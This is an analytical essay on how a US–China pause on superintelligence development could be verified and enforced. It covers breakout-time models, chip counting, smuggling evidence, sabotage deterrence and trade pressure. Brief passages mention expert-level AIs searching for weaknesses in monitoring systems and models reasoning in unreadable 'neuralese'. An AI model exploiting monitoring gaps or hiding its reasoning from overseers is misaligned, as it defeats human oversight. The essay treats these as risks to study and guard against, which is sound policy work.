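How long a breakout takes, and so how long the others have to respond, depends on how far the cheat has to go, how many chips it has and how good its methods are. All three can change while everyone keeps the agreement, so a stop that is stable when governments sign it may become unstable a year or two later. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the paper that supplied the payoffs in the last section, Li Gan works out when that would happen.

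### Catching up with a rival that has stopped

In Gan's main example, one country is six months ahead of another when both agree to pause. The leader's AI has just become good enough to automate machine learning engineering. If the follower secretly continues while the leader keeps its word, the follower catches up after 12 months. That takes twice as long as its original lag because at first about 81% of its progress comes from picking up the leader's ideas, and it has less to pick up as the gap closes.

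A simpler version, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, gives the catch-up time as

ln(1 + *u*) / δ

Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that borrowed ideas close each month, and *u* is the ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own when the leader halts. With *u* at 3.9 and δ at about 13%, the answer is 12 months.

The time the follower needs to catch up starts at 12 months and shrinks as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that each country's compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. Four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so a secret project's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that waits a year before cheating needs 8.61 months to catch up, and one that waits two years needs 5.74. A comparison of the two countries' AI models would show no change over those two years, because the gap between them stays the same.

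An inspection system can become too slow in the same way. Inspectors who take ten months to find a secret project would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but if it began a year later, the follower would overtake the leader before they found it.

### The price of deterrence

Gan combines this shrinking window with the payoffs from the baseline example. Each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint and 1.0 from a race, while a country whose breakout goes unanswered gets 3.2. If inspectors find the secret project in time, the other country restarts its own programme, and the cheating country gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

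Suppose inspectors would discover a secret project at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the response window is *w* months. The chance that they miss it for the whole window is e^(−*mw*). Writing *C* for the value of mutual restraint, *T* for a successful breakout and *R* for a race, a country does at least as well by keeping the agreement if

*C* ≥ *R* + (*T* − *R*) × e^(−*mw*)

Rearranged, this means that *m* must be at least ξ/*w*, where

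ξ = ln[(*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)] = ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383

Gan calls ξ the breakout temptation. If the window halves, inspectors have to be twice as likely to find something in any given month.

Monitoring costs money, and no country will spend more on it than it gains by avoiding a race. If each country pays η for each unit of *m*, the agreement is possible only if

ξ / *w* ≤ (*C* − *R*) / η

The monitoring needed to deter a breakout must cost no more than either country gains from cooperating. Gan sets η at 27, so the two countries would support at most 0.0556 discoveries a month (1.5/27), or one every 18 months on average. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the follower can catch up in less time, the monitoring would cost more than the gain from cooperating.

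| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (discoveries a month) | Value of the agreement after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so both countries would still pay for the agreement at month 18 but not at month 24. They would stop being willing to pay at month 18.9, when the catch-up time passes 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but both governments would rather race than pay for inspectors.

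### What moves the date

Under Gan's assumptions, halving the cost of monitoring lowers the critical window to 3.45 months and lets the agreement last until month 31.8. By then, a breakout could no longer succeed before the pause is scheduled to end at month 36. Doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the start.

The countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research during the pause and let inspectors check it. In Gan's simulations, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. If the assumed risk under mutual restraint falls in the same proportion, from 10% to 6.8%, the value of cooperating rises from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and will pay more for monitoring, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The follower can catch up just as fast as before, but the countries can tolerate a shorter window.

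A delay in responding shortens the agreement by more than the length of the delay. If the leader needs a month to restart its programme after the alarm, the agreement lasts only until month 14.8, and if it needs two months, until month 10.9. The agreement also ends at month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of six.

A secret breakout could succeed sooner when the rivals are more evenly matched. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader relies on its own research, which does not slow down as the gap closes. It would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The two countries could never reach an agreement at the baseline cost of monitoring, but they could if that cost were halved.

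If the countries are equally advanced, one that cheats is ahead from the first day it does so, and the outcome depends on how large a lead it needs for the breakout to be decisive. An agreement can last until month 12.4 if that takes the equivalent of 12 months' full-speed progress, but the agreement cannot start if six months' progress is enough.

A cheat would also have much less left to do if the stop permitted more capable AI. In Gan's model, going from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that beats top human experts in every field takes 18 months at full speed. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half only about three, because better AI speeds up the research.

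### How far to trust month 18.9

Nobody has measured the payoffs or the cost of monitoring. Gan presents the date as the result of one set of assumptions, and other assumptions give very different dates. When Gan uses risks based on the AI Futures Project's scenario, with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the agreement works only between month 6.1, when the leader's threat to restart becomes credible, and month 10.4. If the danger of full-speed development is 25% instead of 75%, countries gain less by avoiding a race, and the agreement fails almost immediately at the baseline cost of monitoring.

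The payoffs also make cheating only mildly tempting. In the earlier example based on Aschenbrenner's argument, the prize for a successful breakout was 100 times the penalty for being caught. With that ratio, ξ would be ln 101, or about 4.6. The critical window would then be nearly seven years at the same cost of monitoring, so a government that believed Aschenbrenner would not be reassured by a 12-month window.

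In this model, the cheapest monitoring that deters a breakout would catch only about 32% of those attempted at the start of the pause, and the other 68% would succeed. That is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but a reckless or mistaken government that tried anyway would probably succeed. Keeping the success rate down to 10% would take 0.19 discoveries a month and cost each country 5.2, more than twice what the agreement is worth. The most monitoring that both countries would pay for would catch about half of all breakouts at the start and fewer later.

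Gan also treats the leader as beaten once the follower overtakes it. But even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited until the scheduled restart at month 36, the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses top experts, at month 39.6. This is because the follower, once ahead, would have nobody to learn from, and its own research would run at about 13% of the leader's pace. In this example, the breakout would matter only if the follower could use its temporary lead, such as by launching the disabling cyberattack that Aschenbrenner fears.

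Gan's argument has compute doubling every six months, or quadrupling each year, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives reasons to expect slower growth. The second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and investors do not know whether a far larger cluster would pay for itself. Slower growth would postpone the end date but not remove it, because a secret project gets faster as long as compute grows at all. This result is the strongest part of Gan's argument, and it does not depend on the choice of payoffs.

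### A year of progress in a day

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a decade of slow progress, relies on rising compute while holding back software from about 2030. The stock of chips would grow about a hundredfold by the start of 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought thinks these chips would be "dry tinder" for an intelligence explosion. He uses the project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes such an explosion about five times as fast. A breakout in 2033 would then run about 25 times as fast as one in 2030, and a breakout in 2040 about 600 times as fast.

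Kokotajlo accepts that a resumed race would go faster, but he guessed to Lawfare that each tenfold change in compute changes the speed by a factor of about three, so a hundredfold increase would make it only about ten times faster. Gan assumes roughly the same relationship. The table shows how long an intelligence explosion would take, assuming it would have taken a year with the chips of 2030.

| Stock of chips | Davidson's figure | Kokotajlo's guess |
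|---|---|---|
| 2030 level | 1 year | 1 year |
| 100 times as many (2033) | About 2 weeks | About 5 weeks |
| 10,000 times as many (2040) | Less than a day | Less than 4 days |

The estimates in both columns are probably too fast for 2040. Some experiments take a fixed time however many chips are available, and an AI could fit a year's research into a day only if it found a way around all of them. But the more cautious figure, five weeks, is still far below the 6.89 months that Gan's example requires, so Davidson's conclusion still holds.

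Besides having chips, a cheater could immediately adopt all the methods that governments had judged too dangerous to use, because Plan A requires companies to publish their methods. By then, many more companies and countries would also have enough chips and know-how to attempt a breakout, and each might move first for fear that another would.

Plan A would also shrink the United States' lead over China. According to figures Davidson takes from the plan, the United States would go from ten times China's compute before the deal to less than twice as much in 2040. China would also have caught up in methods. Davidson worries that this would help China win if the deal collapsed. Gan's results suggest that an agreement between near equals also needs more monitoring from the start.

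How much the tinder matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can hardly increase the danger. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise prevent an explosion, and the risk of extinction is only 10%, a failed Plan A could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

Kokotajlo's main answer is the plan's safeguard, which is to destroy the new data centres if the deal fails. He says in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that this would more or less restore the "pre-deal status quo". He told Lawfare that Plan A could go ahead without this safeguard but would be riskier. If the safeguard worked, it would return the response window to roughly what it was in 2030, apart from the effect of any methods people had learned since. Davidson doubts that governments would detect a breach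 and destroy the chips quickly enough, or be willing to destroy them at all.

### Freezing chips instead of software

Davidson would reverse the plan. Governments would ban new AI data centres and chip factories and let AI improve only through better software, at a slow and controlled pace. Anyone attempting a breakout would then be limited to roughly the chips that existed when the ban began, and a government that wanted to pause completely could do so more easily.

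Davidson acknowledges that this has drawbacks. A shortage of chips would push developers away from large models that reason in readable words and towards smaller ones that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people cannot read. He considers this a serious loss for safety, but argues that researchers will eventually have to learn to control such models unless the world bans them permanently, and that slower progress would give them time to do so with the help of safer AI.

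The other drawback is that software leaks, and a hidden project can copy a rival's ideas more easily than it can get the rival's chips. Davidson suggests improving security and favoring methods that work only on very large clusters. Legal developers could also design their software and chips together so that the software runs badly on other hardware. He thinks these measures would solve part of the problem.

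Some readers of the Forethought essay were less optimistic. One thought software was harder to govern than hardware, which is close to Kokotajlo's reason for allowing growth in chips. This reader also thought software was much less predictable, because someone might invent a kind of AI that learns from far less data and keeps learning while in use.

The risk of a quick secret breakout depends on how often research produces sudden leaps. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one participant responded to fears about secret projects by saying that new designs have rarely made a huge difference while using far less compute than the leading models. But a commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement objected that such a leap would be more dangerous under Plan A, because governments would hold software back while chips accumulate. A single good idea would then have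 thousands of times more hardware to run on.

Davidson says he does not know which approach is safer, and he thinks the AI Futures Project does not know either. He favours starting with a freeze on chips because it is easier to reverse. If researchers found they could not make unreadable models safe, governments could allow more chips, though building them would take a while. But if governments started with Plan A and then found they could not detect a breach in time, they would have to scrap a large part of the economy. Kokotajlo is willing to accept a version of Plan A without new data centres, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. In the same discussion under the project's announcement, one reply counted a version that restricts chips among about five plans that can compete with the published one.

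### Which freeze leaves the most time

Gan's formula for equal rivals allows a rough comparison. The calculation below is not Gan's. It assumes that a breakout needs 12 months at the start of the stop, and it keeps the same payoffs and cost of monitoring. It also treats a method that halves the compute needed for a result as equivalent to twice as many chips. The last month in which the agreement is worth its cost is then

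(1/γ) × ln[(e^(12γ) − 1) / (e^(6.89γ) − 1)]

where γ is half the monthly growth rate of chips and methods combined.

| Chips | Known methods | Agreement lasts until about month |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruple every year | Become 3 times as efficient every year | 8 |
| Quadruple every year | Frozen | 12 |
| Frozen | Become 3 times as efficient every year | 15 |
| Grow 58% a year | Frozen | 32 |
| Frozen | Improve 38% a year | 44 |
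| Frozen | Frozen | No end date |

The threefold gain in efficiency is the slower of the two rates Barnett cites for recent years. Chip growth of 58% a year is the middle of Plan A's range for 2034 to 2040, and 38% is the rate at which a frontier model would take 20 years to fit on 16 chips. The number of months in each row means little, because it depends on payoffs Gan invented, but the rows would stay in the same order with other payoffs.

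Freezing only chips or only methods gains little if the other keeps advancing at its recent pace. Even with Plan A's slower growth in chips, the agreement would stop protecting against a breakout in less than three years, though the plan's second pause lasts about five. Plan A also freezes the use of dangerous methods but not their discovery, and a cheater only needs to know the methods.

The table assumes that the permitted level of AI stays the same. Under both Plan A and Davidson's alternative, that level would rise, so a cheat would have less far to go to reach superintelligence, even if their research got no faster. A slow advance therefore shortens the response window even when everything goes well, and it is worthwhile only if safety research keeps up.

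A secret breakout would take longest if both chips and methods were frozen, and MIRI's draft treaty comes closest to this by restricting research as well as compute. But freezing both would stop general-purpose AI from improving, so governments would have less to gain from staying in the agreement. If they will not accept that, freezing chips and slowing software is safer than freezing software and slowing chips. It rules out the breakouts that would take days, in which a government uses a vastly enlarged stock of legal data centres to build superintelligence.

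A chip freeze offers less protection against a small hidden project, which would benefit from every published improvement. The freeze would offer none if someone found a way to run a superintelligence on so few chips that either government could do it secretly. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion argued that the deal would then survive only if each government was convinced enough of the danger to refuse to run the system, even knowing that the other could.

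## Whether cheating could be detected and punished

Most plans for a stop assume that building superintelligence takes a great many chips, because chips are the easiest thing for inspectors to find. *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, notes that frontier training uses huge amounts of computing power, roughly doubling every six months for a decade. The hardware fills large sites, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. A breach that needs few chips, such as research into better training methods, is much harder to detect. Detecting a breach is also useless unless another government is willing to act on it.

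### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises governments to track AI chips rather than search for secret data centres. Few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each chip as it left the factory. Secret data centres may be hard to spot, and developers are learning to train one model across many sites, so even fairly small sites might need monitoring.

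Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that no chips leave. Future chips could prove roughly where they are by answering signals from servers around the world, since a chip farther from a server takes longer to reply. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, so this would work only if nobody could extract the key.

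Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a secure processor to each AI chip to report on how its owner uses it. Inspectors would test a random sample of these devices as they came off the production line. If they tested one in every 1,000, their chance of catching a batch of *n* compromised devices would be

1 − (0.999)^*n*

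The chance of detection is 63% for a batch of 1,000 chips and 95% for a batch of 3,000. A large forbidden training run would take many more chips, so sampling should expose it. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a thief might need only one compromised device to extract a powerful model, and sampling would almost certainly miss a single device.

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States and China could trace about 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, each using as much electricity as a power plant produces, and manufacturers' customer records would lead to most of the others. In the project's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the untraced 1.5% would be about three million.

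The covert project in the scenario is smaller, with about 500,000. In the online discussion of the plan, a member of the AI Futures Project explained that such a project would be slow because legal companies would be using about half of the 200 million for AI research, 200 times as much as the covert project would have. In the two estimates from the last section, each tenfold increase in compute speeds up an intelligence explosion by a factor of three or five. At those rates, an explosion that would take the legal companies one year would take the covert project between 13 and 41 years. The AI Futures Project's own modelling, which starts from the missing 1.5%, gives somewhat more than a decade.

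These figures depend on how well the United States prepares. The project estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence of a breach. The middle estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as the covert project has in the scenario. The same member thinks inspectors would very probably find a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents later, and that by 2040 better lie detectors and monitoring tools would make governments confident that none existed.

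In the scenario, the deal comes a year before AI can automate coding, and the scenario's authors would worry much more about covert projects if the deal came later. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up AI research, governments may have little of that lead time left.

### What the chips are doing

An inspector who knows where a chip is may still not know what it is being used for. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres keep records of how they use their chips. Inspectors would take a sample of the recorded jobs and rerun it in a data centre that both sides trusted. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

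Electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but it is a poor guide to what the chips are doing if the operator is trying to deceive inspectors. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The group could still run a chatbot, because text takes up little data, but it could not take part efficiently in a large training run, because that requires chips to constantly exchange huge amounts of data. Limiting connections this way would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see anybody's code.

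Most other methods need years of development. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment in Plan A would take one to two years. Until that equipment was ready, governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Scher and Thiergart believe verification is probably feasible even if the world needs it very soon, because such access can often replace missing technology, but it would take a lot of political will.

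Governments could do some of this work before agreeing on any limits. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that in September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends using such talks to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

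### What chip smuggling shows

American export controls have already tested chip tracking. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI compute and about 3% of the world's, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts at around 20 million H100-equivalents. The controls therefore let through roughly twice the share that Plan A expects inspectors to miss.

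Some of the evidence also came late. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. This comparison came out in September 2026, more than eight months after the period it covers. That delay is about as long as it would take, in Gan's main example, for a country that started cheating a year into a pause to overtake its rival. Intelligence agencies may have known sooner.

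Inspectors would also need to know how many chips each country had at the start. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which would be about one million H100-equivalents. But if 660,000 smuggled chips are a third of China's total, that total is about two million. The two estimates may not count the same chips, but they differ by about 5% of the world's stock. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also finds that estimates vary widely, and argues that the United States should require cloud companies to know who their customers are.

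Smuggling is an imperfect guide to how a stop would work. The United States imposed the controls on China, which had no reason to help enforce them and did not let American inspectors count its chips. Under an agreement, both governments would give inspectors access to factories and data centres and help them search for missing chips. If a government were secretly diverting chips itself, though, inspectors would again be working against that government.

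### A far more efficient algorithm

Counting chips would be useless if somebody found a way to build superintelligence with very few of them. Readers raised this objection in the discussion of Plan A, and the human brain suggests that such a method could exist. One reader estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which a single H100 can match. If that is right and someone found an equally efficient algorithm, the covert project's 500,000 chips could run at least 500,000 human-like minds. Alternatively, they could run 5,000 minds at a hundred times human speed, which would each do 25 years of thinking in three months.

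The AI Futures Project replied that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. Plan A would therefore let the number of chips grow while heavily limiting progress in algorithms, which would leave covert projects less to copy.

Those limits would make a far more efficient algorithm less likely to appear soon, but nobody can rule one out. Even ordinary progress would be a problem if research continued at its recent pace. At the slower rate Barnett cites, methods become three times as efficient each year, and the covert project would need about five years to do as much with its chips as the legal companies could have done with 200 times as many in 2029. At the faster rate, sixtyfold a year, it would need about 16 months. In either case, it would need longer if the best new methods worked only on very large clusters. The objection is therefore strongest against a stop that limits chips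 but not research.

Inspectors looking for forbidden research would have to rely mostly on interviews and whistleblowers, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be useful for checking almost any rule. But AI is now doing more of the research, and a project that needs fewer researchers has fewer people who could report it.

Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems that refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for present systems after a few years' work, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones because it would amount to solving the alignment problem.

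### Monitoring or built-in limits

Secure processors could support two kinds of agreement. In what Aarne and Petrie call a verification-based agreement, chips report what their owners do with them, and governments decide how to respond. In a ruleset-based agreement, the rules are built into the hardware, so chips will not run forbidden work.

Limits built into hardware are attractive because they would block most breaches before they began. A reckless leader could not simply order the country's legal data centres to start training a superintelligence, and nobody would need the courage to punish a breach that the hardware had prevented.

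Monitoring may still be more stable than built-in limits, because other countries can respond to a breach faster. If the limits are built in, a country that gets around them can use its chips freely while the others' chips remain locked. The others would have to agree on new rules or remove the locks before restarting their own programmes. In Gan's model, even a short delay in restarting makes the agreement fail months sooner. If the chips only report, the other countries can respond as soon as they learn of the breach, and a government considering cheating knows this in advance.

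Locks would also give a lot of power to whoever could control them. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might hide a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict the other bloc's chips. They mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. A faulty lock could shut down the AI that a country's hospitals and banks depend on, which is worse than the false report a faulty monitor might produce.

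One remedy is for the two blocs to design the processor together. Another is to give each chip two processors, one from each bloc, and shut the device down if their outputs differ. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the second option might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which they think buyers could bear. Each bloc would still have to trust the casing that protected both processors, and might insist on building part of it too.

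### The threat of sabotage

The best-known proposal for punishing a breakout is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, which does not need an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named it in *Superintelligence Strategy* after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now at Meta.

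"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a government cannot tolerate a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because a rival that loses control of its AI endangers everyone, and one that keeps control can dominate everyone else. The paper therefore expects other governments to sabotage any project that comes close. They might begin by spying on it, then covertly spoil its training runs. If that failed, they might openly attack its data centres or power stations, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

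Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists and that governments need only recognise it. A country would find it hard to protect its project by moving it underground. A buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies could sabotage it during construction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and because a treaty without verification or the threat of force would be "toothless". But the sabotage of rival AI projects that the paper describes could help enforce a verified stop. The paper proposes that governments agree in advance on what each level of escalation means, place data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from those that only serve customers. Ordinary AI could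 then continue. However, the paper presents the standoff as a time for countries to prepare to build more capable AI safely, not as an arrangement that would last for decades.

### When to attack

Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND doubts that governments would know when to carry out such a threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that AI will probably improve through many small steps, so there is no obvious point at which a rival's progress justifies an attack. Intelligence about that progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, and a misunderstanding could lead to the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

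He also doubts that the threat is credible. Neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A country that built superintelligence before anyone attacked could also stop the attack, so the threat might encourage countries to hurry.

Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the nuclear comparison backwards. During the Cold War, each side could retaliate after a nuclear attack, so neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, governments would have to be ready to strike before a rival had attacked anyone.

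A treaty would provide part of the missing threshold. Under MIRI's draft, for example, training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP is a breach, even if AI progress is gradual. But few presidents would bomb another nuclear power over one forbidden training run. Most would probably wait for signs of greater danger, and by then they might have little time left to act.

False alarms make this decision harder. Suppose a rival commits a serious breach in 2% of years, and intelligence agencies report a breach in 90% of those years but also in 5% of other years. With these invented figures, only 27% of alarms would be real. If a second, independent and equally accurate check also found a breach, the chance that it was real would rise to 87%. The right to inspect a suspicious site within days could therefore prevent an unnecessary attack and make a necessary one easier to justify.

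Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also improve their intelligence gathering, keep investing in AI so that neither fell far behind, and make their societies more resilient. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country gains complete dominance. If he is right, a late response to a breach would matter less.

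But his alternative would be hard to combine with a stop. He wants the United States to disperse, harden and conceal parts of its AI infrastructure so that no enemy could destroy it, while inspectors need to know where the chips are. Continued investment would also give a country that broke the agreement more resources.

### Data centres within the rival's reach

Plan A tries to make the threat of destruction believable by putting each country's data centres within the other's reach. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, close to China, and China's would be in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If one country broke the deal, the other would stop sending it messages and destroy its data centres.

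Each country would keep some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, about as many as before the deal. Destroying the rest would therefore leave both with some compute and restore the earlier balance, which favoured the United States.

This arrangement removes one of Mazarr's objections, since China could attack data centres in Mongolia without bombing the United States. Tom Davidson raises three further problems in Forethought's essay on dry tinder.

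One risk is that inspectors might not notice a breach quickly enough. With the huge stock of chips that Plan A allows, an intelligence explosion might take only days or weeks. Even if the other side reacted halfway through, the cheating country might already have copied its new model and methods to a safe place, giving it a head start once it rebuilt its data centres. A country with millions of expert-level AIs could also use them to search for weaknesses in the monitoring system. Davidson proposes that every country build safeguards into its AI to prevent this, but accepts that people trying to strengthen the system would need to study the same weaknesses.

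A cheating country might also keep its data centres running long enough to finish, by defending them with troops or disabling the shutdown mechanism in the chips. Davidson suggests keeping each country's armed forces well away from its own data centres. Having more powers involved would make enforcement more complicated. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within China's reach and some within America's. The United States could not then destroy all of Europe's compute without China's help, and would have to trust China not to side with Europe.

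Davidson worries most about whether the cheated country would want to carry out its threat. If the United States cheats and China destroys American data centres in response, China can expect to lose its own in return. If China joins the race instead, both countries keep theirs. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from attacking under nuclear deterrence would here stop China from punishing the breach.

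Carrying out the threat would also leave China further behind. Under Plan A, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%. If both lost their data centres and had to rely on the chips in storage, the United States would have ten times as much compute as China. It would also keep its lead in methods if it had saved its work.

On the same figures, the threat seems more believable coming from the United States. If China cheated, the United States could destroy both countries' data centres and go from having less than twice China's compute to having ten times as much. Chinese negotiators would probably notice that Plan A's main safeguard may therefore deter China better than it deters the United States.

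Even the United States would suffer very heavy losses. Destroying data centres would not be enough, because the cheat could soon replace them if its chip factories and robots survived. By the late 2030s, those factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and he expects far stronger resistance to destroying most of the economy.

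Leaving aside who wins the race, if destruction would make a country lose a quarter of everything it values, it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of losing everything by at least 25 percentage points. A government convinced that a fast intelligence explosion would probably kill everyone might go ahead, but one that put the danger at 10% would not, even if destruction removed the danger completely. Several elections might take place between the signing of the deal and this choice, so the leaders who made the threat might not be the ones who had to carry it out. Davidson suggests letting AI systems carry it out automatically, but that would give them a great deal of power.

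Countries would lose less by carrying out the punishment if the stop had kept the world's stock of chips small. A country that depends on AI for most of its income would hesitate to destroy its own data centres, but one that uses AI about as much as countries do today might accept the loss. This is another advantage of Davidson's plan to freeze the number of chips.

### Trade pressure

Governments may be more willing to use weaker measures, such as trade restrictions. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein propose that the United States threaten to restrict trade with China to get it to agree to a slowdown that binds both countries. They argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

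Governments could use the same pressure to punish a breach. Unlike with a missile strike, a government can tighten trade restrictions step by step and lift them when the other side complies. If the alarm was false, it can apologise and resume trade. Restrictions are therefore better suited than a strike to cases where a breach is uncertain or a country refuses to let inspectors visit a suspicious site.

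China is most vulnerable in chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and the figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Losing foreign supplies would hurt a Chinese project that needed to grow for several years, but it would barely affect one that already had enough chips. In that case, China's government might accept the wider economic damage for a few months if it expected to win. Trade pressure therefore works best when a breakout would be slow.

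Restricting chip exports would work mainly as a penalty against China. China could restrict its own exports in return, but it could not cut the United States off from Nvidia's chip designs. A stop that relied on American sanctions would therefore give China little protection against an American breach. To deter both countries, the agreement would need to include penalties that each could impose on the other, or leave each with enough chips to restart its own programme.

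### Which breaches would be seen, and which answered

How a breach looks from outside affects how soon others would notice it and how they would respond. The table covers the case where inspectors have access to declared data centres and chip factories.

| Breach | Would others notice? | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| A government openly uses its legal data centres for forbidden training | Yes, almost immediately | Trade restrictions and sabotage, or a renewed race |
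| A government secretly does the same | Probably, but perhaps too late if it has a vast stock of chips | Uncertain, because an attack would be very costly |
| A covert project uses hundreds of thousands of chips | Probably, after months or years | Demands for inspection, then trade restrictions or covert sabotage |
| Somebody steals a model's weights | Perhaps | Little that would help, since nobody can recall every copy |
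| Researchers test forbidden ideas on a few chips | Usually not | Prosecution if their own government objects, and otherwise protests |

A covert project that needed ten years and half a million chips would probably fail, because inspectors, spies and whistleblowers would have many chances to find it. The greatest danger would come from a breakout that needed few chips or little time. Other governments might never detect a breakout that needed few chips, and if it needed little time, they would have to decide within days whether to attack a nuclear power.

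Governments may also see small breaches and do nothing. In June 2026, for example, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reported that some companies had bought controlled American chips without a licence. It said new guidance from the Commerce Department allowed them to keep using the chips until further notice (FDD, 2026). The guidance did not require chip makers to check whether their products were going to Chinese subsidiaries in other countries.

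Governments might enforce a stop more strictly than they enforce export controls, because a stop would be meant to prevent extinction. But a country that wanted to cheat could begin with breaches too small to be worth a confrontation. Penalties agreed in advance, such as a temporary cut in chip deliveries for each undeclared cluster, would make it easier to respond to such breaches without threatening war.

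If a rival committed a large breach, a government's easiest response would often be to restart its own programme. This requires no attack, and companies at home would welcome it. The threat of a restart may deter a rival from cheating, but carrying it out would end the stop. Sabotage and trade restrictions could stop the cheating country while everyone else continued to hold back, so a lasting stop would depend on governments being willing to use those measures before restarting their own programmes.

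## Whether ordinary AI would stay ordinary

A stop could fail even if nobody cheated, because the AI that people kept might go on improving within the rules and gradually become the superintelligence the rules were meant to prevent. How likely that is depends on where governments draw the line and what can still change below it.

### Compute, tools and human experts

A cap on training compute is the easiest limit to enforce, because inspectors can count chips. But compute is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and often far less. They included models that advanced the frontier. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have allowed most of that year's models, though MIRI's much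 lower ceiling would probably have blocked them.

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would also consider a system's autonomy (how far it acts without people), generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). He would bar superintelligence and full AGI, by which he means any system that is strong in all three. He calls the rest "tool AI".

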